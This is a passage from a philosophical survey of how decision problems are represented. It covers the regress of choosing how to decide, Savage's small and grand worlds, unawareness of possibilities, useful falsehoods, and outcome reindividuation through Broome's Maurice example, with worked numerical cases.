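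Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, objects that as the levels climb into the transfinite, the problems have less and less to do with the ones people face. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement may think about how to decide, and occasionally about how to choose a way of deciding, but the effort rises quickly with each level and the benefits soon shrink. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) similarly argues that reasoning about the costs of reasoning is typically harder than the problem it was supposed to simplify.

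Lipman's partial reply is that the modeler goes through the sequence, not the agent, so the saver doesn't have to think about infinitely many levels. But the model still assumes that the saver has some view of how good every procedure in an enormous set would be, and takes the one that seems best. That is a reasonable way to show that a theory is consistent, but a saver or a photographer couldn't follow it as advice.

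### Stopping at a default

In practice, people often use whatever representation comes to mind. Schwarz considers the suggestion that an agent at a fork in the road must choose a process, such as calculating or trusting instinct, before choosing which way to go. If the agent can choose a process without first choosing how to choose it, Schwarz asks, why can't the agent go left without first choosing a process? Going left, going right and sitting down to calculate all seem to be things the agent can just do.

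Harris likewise argues that every decision is forced, because you must either decide now or keep deliberating, and recommends doing your best when forced. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the regress of reasoning about when to stop reasoning "Hamlet's problem". It avoids the regress by not requiring a best stopping point and accepting that the highest level of reasoning may be less than optimal. Deciding what is relevant produces another regress, because you may have to look at irrelevant things to find out that they are irrelevant. The proposed solution is not to start this regress, since most irrelevant things never enter the analysis and so don't need to be excluded.

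People may also stop reasoning because they can't continue. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) models game players who have a limited capacity to process information. Each further level of reasoning uses some of that capacity, and players stop when it runs out. This may well describe what happens, but running out of capacity after three levels doesn't show that three was the right number.

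Sometimes an agent has a good reason to stop deliberating that doesn't depend on any disputed probability. The wrong choice can cost the photographer at most $5,000, so further thought that costs more than that can't be worthwhile, whatever the probability of Paris. For small everyday choices, where the most you can lose is a few cents or a few minutes, this limit justifies taking a default almost at once.

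But it doesn't make the default correct. A photographer who habitually lists cities will stay, one who thinks in regions will fly, and neither can rebut the other. Settling for a good enough act doesn't remove the difficulty either. If the photographer wants an expected value of at least $4,500, both acts are good enough by both tables. At $5,200, only flying is good enough by both. At $6,000, only staying is good enough, and only by the three-city table. Thorstad objects to this way of ending the regress, arguing that someone who settles for good enough must still choose what counts as good enough, and often deliberates about it.

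### Going by past results

Another way to avoid choosing a scoring standpoint is to calculate how much the photographer would have earned in the past by following each table. Suppose she has records of 20 similar rumours, each naming one foreign city and two American ones, with the same payoffs. If the celebrity turned up abroad 8 times, staying every time would have earned 12 × $10,000 = $120,000. Flying every time would have earned (8 × $5,000) + (12 × $6,000) = $112,000. Following the three-city table would therefore have earned $8,000 more.

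This has the advantage that the money was really there to be earned, whichever table the photographer prefers. But the result can be fragile. If the celebrity had turned up abroad 9 times instead of 8, staying would have earned $110,000 and flying $111,000. The photographer must also decide which rumours count as similar, which is a choice about how to represent the problem. Rumours about actresses, about Paris and from this source might each favour a different table.

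Even a good record is awkward for the two tables, because it makes them unnecessary. A photographer who knows that 8 out of 20 such celebrities were abroad is no longer ignorant and can put the probability of Paris at about 0.4, which makes staying better than flying. The record serves the same purpose as the third standpoint, but with evidence in place of an arbitrary q. That is an improvement, but it requires enough past cases, and the regress is most troublesome in new situations.

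A record of results also doesn't determine the utilities. It shows how many dollars each table would have earned, but not whether the photographer should care about total earnings or about paying the rent every month. The photographer could have paid the rent all 20 times by flying, but only 12 times by staying.

### Reflecting until nothing changes

An agent could instead keep reflecting until further reflection makes no difference. Lipman's fixed point is a set of options, but an agent's opinions can also reach a fixed point. In *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, Trammell (2021) considers someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct, unsure which theory to use for handling that uncertainty, and so on. Trammell looks for conditions under which the uncertainty converges.

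The photographer's case shows how this might work. Suppose there are two reasonable ways to weigh the tables, one giving the three-city table 3/4 of the weight and the other giving it 1/4. They put Paris at 0.375 and 0.458, on opposite sides of 4/9 (about 0.444), so they disagree about what to do. Now suppose the photographer weighs these two figures in the same two ways, 3/4 to 1/4 and 1/4 to 3/4. The results are 0.396 and 0.438, which are both below 4/9 and so favour staying. Every later figure will be an average of these two and will also fall below 4/9, so the photographer can stop after two steps, even though the probability is not yet settled.

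This is an attractive reason to stop, because it shows that further reflection would be pointless, not just tiring. But the answer depends on which ways of weighing the photographer considers reasonable. Suppose that at each level one candidate weights both figures equally and the other gives all the weight to the two-region table's side. The first step gives 0.417 and 0.5, and the second gives 0.458 and 0.5. Both figures are now above 4/9, so the photographer should fly. If instead one candidate always gives all the weight to one side and the other gives it all to the opposite side, the figures stay at 1/3 and 1/2 however long the photographer reflects.

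Stability is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Someone who accepts the three-city table and uses it to score representations will rank it best, and someone who does the same with the two-region table will rank that one best, so both are already at a fixed point. If further reflection would not change your mind, you have no reason to continue, but that may only be because you are judging your opinions by those same opinions.

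### Judging from outside

Someone other than the agent can evaluate how it represents problems, as a designer evaluates a machine. Artificial intelligence has a precise version of this idea, called bounded optimality. According to *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021), a program is bounded optimal for a given machine and environment if running it yields a higher expected utility than running any other program in a given class. The program doesn't have to calculate that it is the best one.

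*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* compares this approach to a shift in ethics from judging individual acts to judging general policies. It cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of how a philosophy department admits PhD students, and agrees with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. A department could adjust its procedure over the years until it works well, without anyone being able to explain why it does.

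Thorstad also judges ways of deciding from outside, but argues for judging acts, ways of deciding and ways of choosing how to decide separately, each by its own expected utility. He illustrates the need for this with a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many people say 10 cents instead of 5 because they replace "$1.00 more than the ball" with "$1.00". This simplification is a mistake, but a policy of usually trusting such quick simplifications may still be best, since checking every answer would take too much effort. On Thorstad's view, the policy can be rational even when the simplification and the answer are not.

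This removes the need to find one solution for all the levels at once. People face a problem only at the levels where they have options, probably the first few, and each of those levels can have its own best solution. But the verdicts may conflict. For example, the photographer might be right to adopt a quick table but wrong to take the flight it ranks highest.

External evaluation also gives less guidance. The three-city table may be the best one for the photographer to use, but a photographer who doesn't know this can't act on it. The observer also needs probabilities and utilities. An observer who knows that Roberts is in Los Angeles will score the three-city table at $10,000 and the two-region table at $6,000. One who knows that she is in Paris will score them at $0 and $5,000. Scoring this way rewards the photographer for good luck. An observer who has only the photographer's evidence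 faces the same choice between 1/3 and 1/2, and merely being an outside observer doesn't settle it.

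## Accuracy: what a simplified representation may leave out

Each of the photographer's tables scores best by its own figures, so the photographer might ask instead which is more accurate. But even a good decision table omits almost everything. Bradley's table for the bus trip leaves out the driver, the route and what you will do when you arrive. These omissions don't make it false, but leaving out heavy traffic would make it seriously misleading.

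### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage explains the difference with another example about eggs. Suppose you care only about the one brown egg in a dozen. If you take that egg as your whole world, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete description. If you take the dozen as your world, the same sentence covers 2,048 (2¹¹) complete descriptions, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs. Going from the dozen to the single egg merges possibilities without ruling any out. You could also simplify by ignoring the possibility that the brown egg is rotten, but Savage suggests this only for states that the person regards as virtually impossible.

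The single egg is a small world. The grand world distinguishes everything the person cares about. In the grand world, a person makes only one decision, which is how to live, and it includes a plan for every contingency. Savage calls it "utterly ridiculous" to demand such a plan of anyone, since people can't even plan a picnic or play chess so thoroughly. Instead, they isolate a small problem and plan thoroughly within it. He can't say exactly how they should choose the small world, but believes the choice may be a matter of judgement and experience.

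Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes such remarks to show that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds, and complains that modern Bayesians treat it as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. Binmore is right about how Savage expected people to use the theory. But Savage also judges a small world by whether it agrees with the grand world, so the theory has to make sense in the grand world too.

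The comparison with the grand world matters because small-world outcomes are less certain than they look. In one of Savage's examples, Jones chooses among three apparently certain outcomes: buying a sedan for $1,000, buying a convertible for the same price, or keeping the money. The convertible is a good buy only if he gets the long holiday somewhere warm that he hopes for, and he would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money. Owning the convertible is therefore a gamble, and Savage treats it, like every small-world outcome, as an act in the grand world with its own expected utility.

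Savage calls a small world a microcosm, and completely satisfactory, if it obeys all of his axioms and its probabilities and utilities match those of the grand world. A small world that obeys the axioms but may not match the grand world is a pseudo-microcosm. Savage proved that the grand-world expected utilities of the outcomes always work as utilities in the small world, so any mismatch must come from the probabilities. These can be wrong even when the agent's preferences are perfectly consistent.

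### Health insurance and a misleading probability

Bradley's insurance problem, with some figures added, shows how this can happen. Suppose the probability that you will be in poor health next year is 0.15, and your income after premiums and payouts will be as follows:

| | Good health (0.85) | Poor health (0.15) | Expected value, counting income alone | Expected value, if income counts double in poor health |
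|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't insure | 100 | 40 | 91 | 97 |
| Insure | 90 | 80 | 88.5 | 100.5 |

Not insuring is the better choice if you count income alone, but insuring is better if each unit of income is worth twice as much to you in poor health. The first calculation uses the correct probabilities and incomes, but it wrongly treats 40 units of income as equally valuable whether you are well or ill.

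Now suppose you always choose in the way that suits someone for whom income counts double in poor health. An observer who doesn't know this describes your choices in a small world whose outcomes are incomes and whose states include your health. (They also include a long series of coin tosses, because Savage's proof needs states that divide very finely.) Your preferences satisfy all the axioms, since you prefer more income to less whether you are well or ill. The observer can therefore use the theorem to work out your probability of poor health from your choices. For any two incomes, the result is

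Q(poor health) = P(poor health) × D(poor health) ÷ D(average)

where P is your real probability, D(poor health) is what the difference between the two incomes is worth to you in poor health, and D(average) is what it is worth on average. The difference between 100 and 40 is worth 60 in good health and 120 in poor health, which averages 69. The observer will therefore conclude that your probability of poor health is 0.15 × 120 ÷ 69, or about 0.26.

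Using this probability and income alone, the observer values insuring at 87.4 and not insuring at 84.3, and so correctly predicts that you will insure. The excessive probability exactly offsets the missing effect of illness on the value of money, but only for choices about your own income. Suppose you can place a bet for a friend that pays the friend 4 if your health is poor and costs the friend 1 if it is good, and your friend's money matters equally to you in either case. With a probability of 0.15, the bet is worth −0.25 and you should decline. With the observer's probability of 0.26, it seems to be worth 0.30, so someone who relied on that figure would wrongly advise you to accept.

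Savage found that a small world is not a pseudo-microcosm if the difference in value between any two of its outcomes is the same, on average, whichever of its events occurs. Lottery draws usually meet this condition, because the value of $1,000 to you doesn't depend on which number is drawn. Health fails it, because the same 60 units of income are worth 120 when you are ill. Savage thought there was little danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real one, but he had no practical way to check, because the condition refers to grand-world utilities, which the small world is supposed to let people ignore. He called this "ground for caution". The danger seems greater than he thought, since illness, unemployment and inflation all affect how much money is worth.

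### Joyce's requirement

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce proposes that if you rely on a preference you formed in a small world, you should regard it as your best estimate of what you would prefer in the grand world. You don't have to work through the grand world to check, but you are committed to thinking that you would make the same choice if you did.

A person fails this requirement if they compare incomes while believing that money matters twice as much in illness, because that belief would reverse their choice. Another person can meet it with the same table if they have thought about illness and expect relatives to pay the extra costs. They may be wrong about the relatives, but they aren't ignoring their own beliefs.

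A rough judgement is often enough to meet this requirement. If income counts k times as much in poor health as in good health, not insuring is worth 85 + 6k and insuring is worth 76.5 + 12k, so insuring is better whenever k is greater than about 1.4. You need only be fairly confident that money would matter at least 1.5 times as much in poor health. You don't need to know that k is exactly 2, or how your finances, friendships and state of mind combine to produce that figure.

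Joyce also objected that David Lewis's causal decision theory does not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) tries to meet this objection with a variant of Lewis's theory that uses causal models, which represent what would happen if someone intervened to change one part of a situation.

Theories without probabilities also face this problem. Conviction Narrative Theory holds that people facing serious uncertainty choose by finding a story that makes sense of their situation. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, accuses its supporters of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing in the grand world but praise their own theory for how it handles small worlds. The charge seems fair, since a story also leaves things out, and someone who acts on it relies on a fuller story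 ending the same way.

### What stays constant when an outcome is divided

In Jeffrey's framework, as the bus example showed, dividing a possibility more finely doesn't change the value of an act, provided that the coarse possibility had the right utility. That condition can be stated exactly. Dividing a possibility A into A₁ and A₂ replaces P(A) × U(A) with P(A₁) × U(A₁) + P(A₂) × U(A₂). These are equal if

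U(A) = P(A₁ given A) × U(A₁) + P(A₂ given A) × U(A₂)

Jeffrey's formula for desirability requires this equation to hold for every possibility, with all the probabilities conditional on the act. You can therefore keep dividing possibilities until you reach the grand world without changing the value of an act.

Getting the coarse utility wrong can reverse a choice. Suppose being uninsured and ill is worth 110 to you if your family helps and 50 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. The average is then 80, the figure used in the insurance table (an income of 40, counted double). If you pictured only the case in which your family helps, you would use 110 instead. Not insuring would then seem to be worth 101.5, more than the 100.5 from insuring, and you would wrongly choose not to insure.

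A coarse table can be perfectly accurate, but only if its user can estimate an average without listing what goes into it. People can often do this in familiar situations. Someone who has been ill before may have a good idea of how bad it would be to be ill without insurance, even if they have never listed all the ways it could go. Someone buying an unfamiliar kind of policy has much less experience to base an estimate on.

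### Possibilities nobody has thought of

An agent's average can't include a possibility the agent hasn't thought of. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* uses the term "state space uncertainty" for cases where the agent's list of states isn't exhaustive, and argues that Savage's theory for small worlds can't accommodate them.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count you as aware of a possibility if you could factor it into your decision without further evidence or reflection. Early industrialists were unaware in this sense that their factories could change the climate. Someone who knows that interest rates change but forgets it while choosing a flat is also unaware. Steele and Stefánsson also describe a conservationist in Australia who is considering releasing a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her decision table has two states, one in which the moth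 eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't. She hasn't considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. When Australians released such a moth in the 1920s, it did eradicate the cactus, but some other imported pest controls did much worse. Her table would be equally incomplete whether or not the moth became a pest.

Suppose a tenant is deciding whether to buy a flat or keep renting, and thinks the rent will either rise or not. The tenant then realises that the landlord might sell the rented flat. Steele and Stefánsson call this expansion, because the new possibility lies outside all the old ones. If the tenant instead realises that interest rates might rise, each old possibility divides in two. They call this refinement. It resembles the division of outcomes in Jeffrey's framework, but the tenant had no opinion about interest rates when setting the coarse utilities,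 so there is little reason to expect those utilities to be the right averages.

What should happen to the old probabilities when the tenant thinks of something new? The usual rule for learning doesn't apply, because it requires the new possibility to have had a probability already. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, set out axioms for people whose range of possibilities grows, including one on which the ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts are under consideration. In the resulting rule, as Steele and Stefánsson state it, two incompatible possibilities keep the same relative probability:

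P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B)

where P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P⁺ is the probability afterwards. If the tenant thought a higher rent twice as likely as the alternative, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and now gives a sale a probability of 1/4, the other two become 1/2 and 1/4. The rule doesn't determine how probable the sale should be.

Steele and Stefánsson discuss Anna Mahtani's example of what can go wrong. Someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead, and you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.1. Keeping heads and the lion equally probable would mean lowering both to 0.45. But the coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and only the lion should fall, to 0.4.

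In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Someone then suggests that they are planning your surprise party, which hadn't occurred to you. You reasonably come to think an affair less likely relative to friendship, although the rule requires the relative probability of these two explanations to stay the same.

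A defender of the rule could split this into two steps. First you become aware of the party, which leaves the old ratio unchanged, and then you learn something that changes it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing explains the second step. This seems right, because you have seen nothing new since your partner went into the house. The suggestion changes what you can conclude from evidence you already had.

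They accept that the rule works when the new possibility doesn't affect the old comparison. For example, the possibility of a sale shouldn't change how likely the tenant thinks noisy neighbours are compared with quiet ones. But the tenant can judge whether a possibility affects the comparison only after thinking of it, so no general rule can guarantee beforehand that the missing possibilities are harmless. This also limits what Joyce's requirement can achieve, since the conservationist may sincerely regard her choice as her best estimate of what she would prefer in the grand world.

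People can suspect that they have missed something. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of every other way the world might be, as a column for "anything else" in the table would require, but they think a vaguer column is useful for someone who expects surprises. Their example is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose a policymaker gives a total probability of 0.9 to the events she can describe, and thinks going ahead is better by 10 in all of them. She should still abstain if she expects going ahead to be worse by more than 90 in the remaining cases, because a loss of 90 with probability 0.1 offsets a gain of 10 with probability 0.9.

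Karni and Vierø (2016) provide axioms for agents of this kind, who assign a probability to discovering something they can't yet imagine and a utility to whatever it turns out to be. The axioms make such an attitude consistent, but the policymaker can't derive her figure of 90 from them. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that past surprises in similarly novel or complex situations can indicate when to expect more. That may help her estimate the probability of a surprise, but it helps much less with estimating how bad the surprise would be.

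### Errors that do no harm and errors that help

An inaccurate table often leads to the same choice as an accurate one. In the insurance example, let p be the probability of poor health. If income counts double in poor health, you should insure when p is greater than 1/9. If you ignore this effect, you will insure only when p is greater than 1/5, so you will choose wrongly only when p is between 1/9 and 1/5. At 0.05 you will go without insurance whether or not you account for the effect, and at 0.3 you will insure either way. At 0.15, the same mistake leads you to go without insurance, which lowers your expected utility by 3.5.

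Some errors are useful. Suppose you always reach the station five minutes later than you intend and keep missing your train. If you set your watch ten minutes fast and don't correct for it, you will arrive five minutes early. The false time makes up for your habit of running late, just as the false probability of 0.26 made up for a missing fact about illness. Like that probability, it can do harm elsewhere. If a call is supposed to last until noon, you will hang up ten minutes too early. Leaving earlier with an accurate watch would be better, if you could manage it.

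Useful falsehoods of this kind depend on a particular defect in the person who uses them and a particular range of choices. If you cure the defect or apply the falsehood to other choices, it may become an ordinary mistake. An accurate representation is more versatile, because you can use it for problems you didn't have in mind when you made it. So even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to value accuracy, especially in a representation they expect to use often and for many purposes.

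### Does benefit make a false representation rational?

Philosophers distinguish reasons that bear on whether a belief is true from reasons that bear on the benefit of holding it. Dark clouds are the first kind of reason to believe that it will rain, while the $20,000 offered to the photographer for believing that the probability of Paris is 1/2 is the second kind. Evidentialists hold that only truth-related reasons can make a belief rational, and that the money is at most a reason to bring the belief about. Pragmatists reply that holding a belief has good and bad effects, as any other state does, so a large enough benefit can make the belief rational.

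An agent who represents a decision falsely isn't necessarily irrational. Bradley distinguishes being mistaken from being irrational, and takes rationality to require only that an agent's attitudes fit together. Someone who drinks vinegar believing it is wine has made a mistake, but not necessarily an irrational choice. It is harder to assess someone who has evidence that a representation is false but adopts it anyway because they expect to benefit from it.

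Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) describes cases in which a false belief would make someone's beliefs more accurate overall, so it is too simple to say that evidentialists care about truth and pragmatists about everything else. In one case, Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. More children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the others will come out with probability 1/2. If she is certain that the child isn't there, they will all come out, so she can predict correctly what every one of them will do.

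Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse, and a belief's inaccuracy is the square of the difference between Emily's probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. If she believes what she sees, that belief has an inaccuracy of 0. But the best probability she can then assign to each of the ten children coming out is 1/2, so each of those beliefs has an inaccuracy of 1/4, and her total is 2.5. If she denies that there is a child in front of her, that belief has an inaccuracy of 1, but she can be certain, and right, that the other ten will come out. Her total is then 1, so she should deny what is in front of her if she wants the most accurate beliefs overall.

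Few people would call that belief rational. The summerhouse children give Emily no evidence about the child she can see, even though the benefit they offer consists entirely of true beliefs. So it seems that a truth-related reason for a belief has to bear on the truth of that belief, and that gains in the accuracy of other beliefs are a benefit like the photographer's money.

Emily's case is evidence for the evidentialist view of belief, but adopting a representation can still be judged by its benefits. If nothing mattered except the accuracy of her beliefs, it would be rational for Emily to take a pill that made her deny what she sees, even though the resulting belief would be unsupported. Similarly, a company can have good reason to use a decision tree with a figure it knows is too high, if its managers otherwise underestimate that risk. They don't have to believe the figure to plan with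 it. The watch, however, works only while you forget that it is fast. You can rationally choose to set it that way, and the false belief about the time is one of the consequences of that choice.

In another of Greaves's cases, truth and benefit don't conflict. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. He would be right if he were certain of success, and equally right if he were certain of failure, so he would lose no accuracy by choosing the confidence that gets him across.

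### When using a representation changes what is true

Adopting a representation can make it accurate, as in Bob's case, but it can also make it inaccurate. Suppose a navigation app gives its users a 90% probability that a side road will be clear, based on mornings when few people took it. If all the users then take the side road, the probability may fall to 10%. The 90% figure was correct for the earlier mornings but would no longer be correct once the users acted on it. One way to check such a table is to ask whether its probabilities would still be correct if its users chose the acts it favours.

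A well-known example in decision theory fails this check for some agents. In the example, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smokers are more likely to have the lesion, but smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it, since abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. But if everyone in a population enjoys smoking and follows this theory, everyone smokes, with or without the lesion, and smoking is no longer a sign of having it. The example's probabilities are consistent, but they can't be accurate for those agents.

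One response is that the decision problem is defective for such agents. If they could never be in the situation as described, doing badly in it doesn't count against how they choose. Lewis resisted this kind of reply because he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and lack self-knowledge. A smoker may know the general statistics without realising that they don't apply to someone who smokes for their own reasons. For that smoker, the inaccurate table may be the best one available, and advice about how to choose by it is still useful. But comparing ways of choosing by their results requires a description that would stay true of agents who chose in those ways.

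## Fit with the agent's values

A decision table can be accurate and still not fit the agent's values. "You will spend the holiday at home" may be true whether you wanted a rest or were too frightened to go climbing. If you care about the difference, a table with a single outcome called "home" combines two outcomes that you value differently. A representation fits your values if it lists such outcomes separately.

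### Maurice's holiday

John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) contains a well-known example. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. (Turning down the mountains for Rome seems cultured to him, not cowardly.)

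These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. No utilities can represent them, because home would need a higher utility than Rome, Rome a higher one than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher one than home.

The circle disappears if Maurice splits "home" into two outcomes. Suppose that staying at home is worth 3 to him, Rome 2 and mountaineering 1, and that feeling like a coward takes away 3:

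| Alternatives | Utilities | Maurice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | 3 or 2 | Home |
| Rome or mountaineering | 2 or 1 | Rome |
| Home or mountaineering | 0 or 1 | Mountaineering |

Staying home without cowardice is now the best of the four outcomes, and staying home with cowardice is the worst. Maurice makes the same choices as before, but they no longer look inconsistent.

### If every split is allowed

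The same method works for people with much worse reasons. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) describes Herb, an investor whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. If he lists "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" as separate outcomes, he can rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, which makes his preferences transitive. Anyone can do this with any circle of preferences, so transitivity forbids nothing if every split is allowed.

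Broome uses this problem against moderate Humeanism. David Hume thought that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable. Moderate Humeans agree that no preference is irrational by itself, but hold that preferences can be irrational in combination, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Broome argues that if they allow every split, no combination of choices is irrational either. If they allow only some, they need a rule for which ones, and he thinks any such rule will count some preferences as irrational by themselves.

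Broome accepts the second option and suggests two rules for carrying it out. The first treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people split outcomes as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between the parts when nothing justifies a preference. The rules have much the same effect on Herb. Under the first, he has only one outcome called "Fiat". Under the second, he can list it twice, but he must value both entries equally, so he can't rank one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen. Maurice may be able to justify his distinction, because Broome thinks a difference justifies a preference if it affects how good the outcome is, and staying at home is worse if it really would be cowardly.

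It is hard to say in general which differences count. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To tell whether feeling silly justifies a preference the way being a coward does, we would have to know whether it is rational for Maurice to care about feeling silly, which is what the rule was supposed to help decide. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez similarly objects that no one can use Broome's principle to assess preferences without already knowing which preferences are rational.

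Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all such limits. Suppose rationality requires indifference between a blue mug and a green one, but someone prefers blue and pays a dollar extra for it. A decision table that lists both outcomes as "a mug" makes this look like throwing away a dollar, yet the buyer got what they wanted. Schwarz would say that the desire may be irrational but that the buyer acted correctly in light of it. This seems the better description, because it places any fault in the desire rather than in the choice.

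Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can then fit expected utility theory, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. But an imagined goal may not be the agent's own. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) endorse James Dreier's point that a concern which would make someone's preferences consistent is no defence if the person doesn't have it. If Herb cares only about returns, splitting "Fiat" attributes to him a concern he lacks, and his preferences are inconsistent. If he also minds what he passed up, the split is correct and his preferences are unusual but consistent. So transitivity does rule out some preferences, provided that what an agent cares about is determined by more than the agent's choices.

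### The same choices with different values

An agent's choices alone can't determine which outcome to split. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick, so the outcome to split in her case is "Rome".

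The difference matters when all three options are available. Suppose Maurice feels like a coward if he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, and Mauricette feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Maurice should then go to Rome, because staying at home is now worth 0 to him. Mauricette should go mountaineering, because she would be homesick in Rome and prefers mountaineering to staying at home. A travel agent who knew only their earlier choices could easily book the wrong holiday for one of them.

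One could ask agents what they care about. Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. Maurice can never face this choice, because the chance to go mountaineering is what makes staying at home cowardly. If he would prefer it, his ranking of the four outcomes is transitive. His answer therefore lets us test whether his preferences are transitive, but Mamou points out that Mauricette need not prefer home to mountaineering under any description, although her preferences seem just as reasonable. The question helps only if the person asking it already knows which outcome to split. Filipović adds that Herb could give the answer Dreier wants about his shares and still seem to have cyclic preferences.

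### Mamou's reply to Broome

Mamou replies that the dilemma rests on expecting decision theory to do something outside its scope. A textbook problem about choosing between bets on the colour of a ball lists only sums of money as outcomes, and readers understand that nothing else matters to the agent. If the agent also liked some colours for their own sake, the table should have included that. Mamou holds that every representation comes with the assumption that it includes everything the agent cares about in the choice, and calls this the relevance claim. Decision theory presupposes this claim and does not address whether it is true.

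If the table with three outcomes includes everything Maurice cares about, his preferences are inconsistent. If he also cares about cowardice, the table with four outcomes is the right one and he is consistent. He can't defend himself by claiming that both tables are complete. A separate theory of representation, which an agent would apply before decision theory, would determine which one is complete. Mamou understands moderate Humeanism as a view about preferences within a given representation, so on this reading its supporters can accept limits on splitting outcomes without giving it up.

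Mamou separates the two stages because they can go wrong independently. Someone who describes a problem badly may still choose well by that description, and a good description doesn't guarantee a good choice. If a single theory judged both, a person who chose inconsistently could always blame their description of the problem.

Jeffrey's framework doesn't make the first stage unnecessary. If Maurice thought cowardice as likely as not, the average desirability of staying at home would be (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5. He would then go to Rome, which has a desirability of 2, when he could have had a pleasant time at home, which has a desirability of 3. He can avoid this mistake by noticing that staying at home isn't cowardly when Rome is the only alternative. But he will notice this only if he has thought of cowardice as a feature of the problem, and the formula doesn't supply that feature.

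The reply succeeds against the claim that consistency becomes empty within decision theory. It doesn't show that a Humean can find a suitable theory of representation, and Mamou leaves open whether one could be a Humean at that earlier stage. Filipović argues that any such theory will face Broome's dilemma again. If the agent's own interests determine which differences are relevant, even Herb can probably justify his split. If something else determines this, the theory of representation needs norms that don't come from consistency.

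### Paying to go round in a circle

Filipović proposes avoiding the finer descriptions. Outcomes would be things like "home" and "Rome", which people can choose and exchange regardless of the alternatives. This means giving up transitivity as a universal requirement, since Maurice's preferences are circular and seem reasonable. He could still decide, for instance by taking the first option he finds acceptable.

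Part of the case for this proposal is an argument about exploitation. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering ticket, and each exchange costs him 0.1. He pays to swap the ticket for a trip to Rome, then pays again to give up Rome and stay at home. The seller now offers him the mountains. Refusing would be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started, having lost 0.3. Splitting "home" into separate outcomes hasn't protected him. Broome thinks the scheme is unfair, as if someone had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him, because the last offer spoils the outcome he had just paid for. Filipović replies that the seller needs no trick or secret information, so a requirement of rationality that has any practical point ought to protect Maurice from such trades.

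However, the finer description protects Maurice if he can see the last offer coming. He would know that giving up Rome leads to mountaineering after three payments, worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whereas keeping Rome after one payment is worth 1.9. So he should keep Rome. To work this out, he has to know that home will be worth 3 before the offer and 0 after it, and he can't represent this in a table with only one "home". The possibility of exploitation is therefore a poor reason for him to use the coarser table.

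### Representing a situation to achieve one's ends

In *Framing it right?*, Mamou develops the kind of theory of representation that the earlier paper called for. Its standard is whether a representation achieves the ends the agent cares about, so a representation can be selective, and the differences to include are those that the agent cares about. (Mamou also uses the theory to explain when it is irrational to respond to the way someone words a choice.)

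Like V(R), which scores a representation by expected utility after costs, this test judges a representation as a means, and for Maurice the two can give the same result. If he faces each of the three pairs equally often, the table with two "homes" leads him to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, an average of 2. A table that always counts home as 3 leads him to stay at home rather than go mountaineering, so he gets 3, 2 and 0, an average of 5/3. The finer table serves his ends better and, before costs, scores 1/3 higher per choice.

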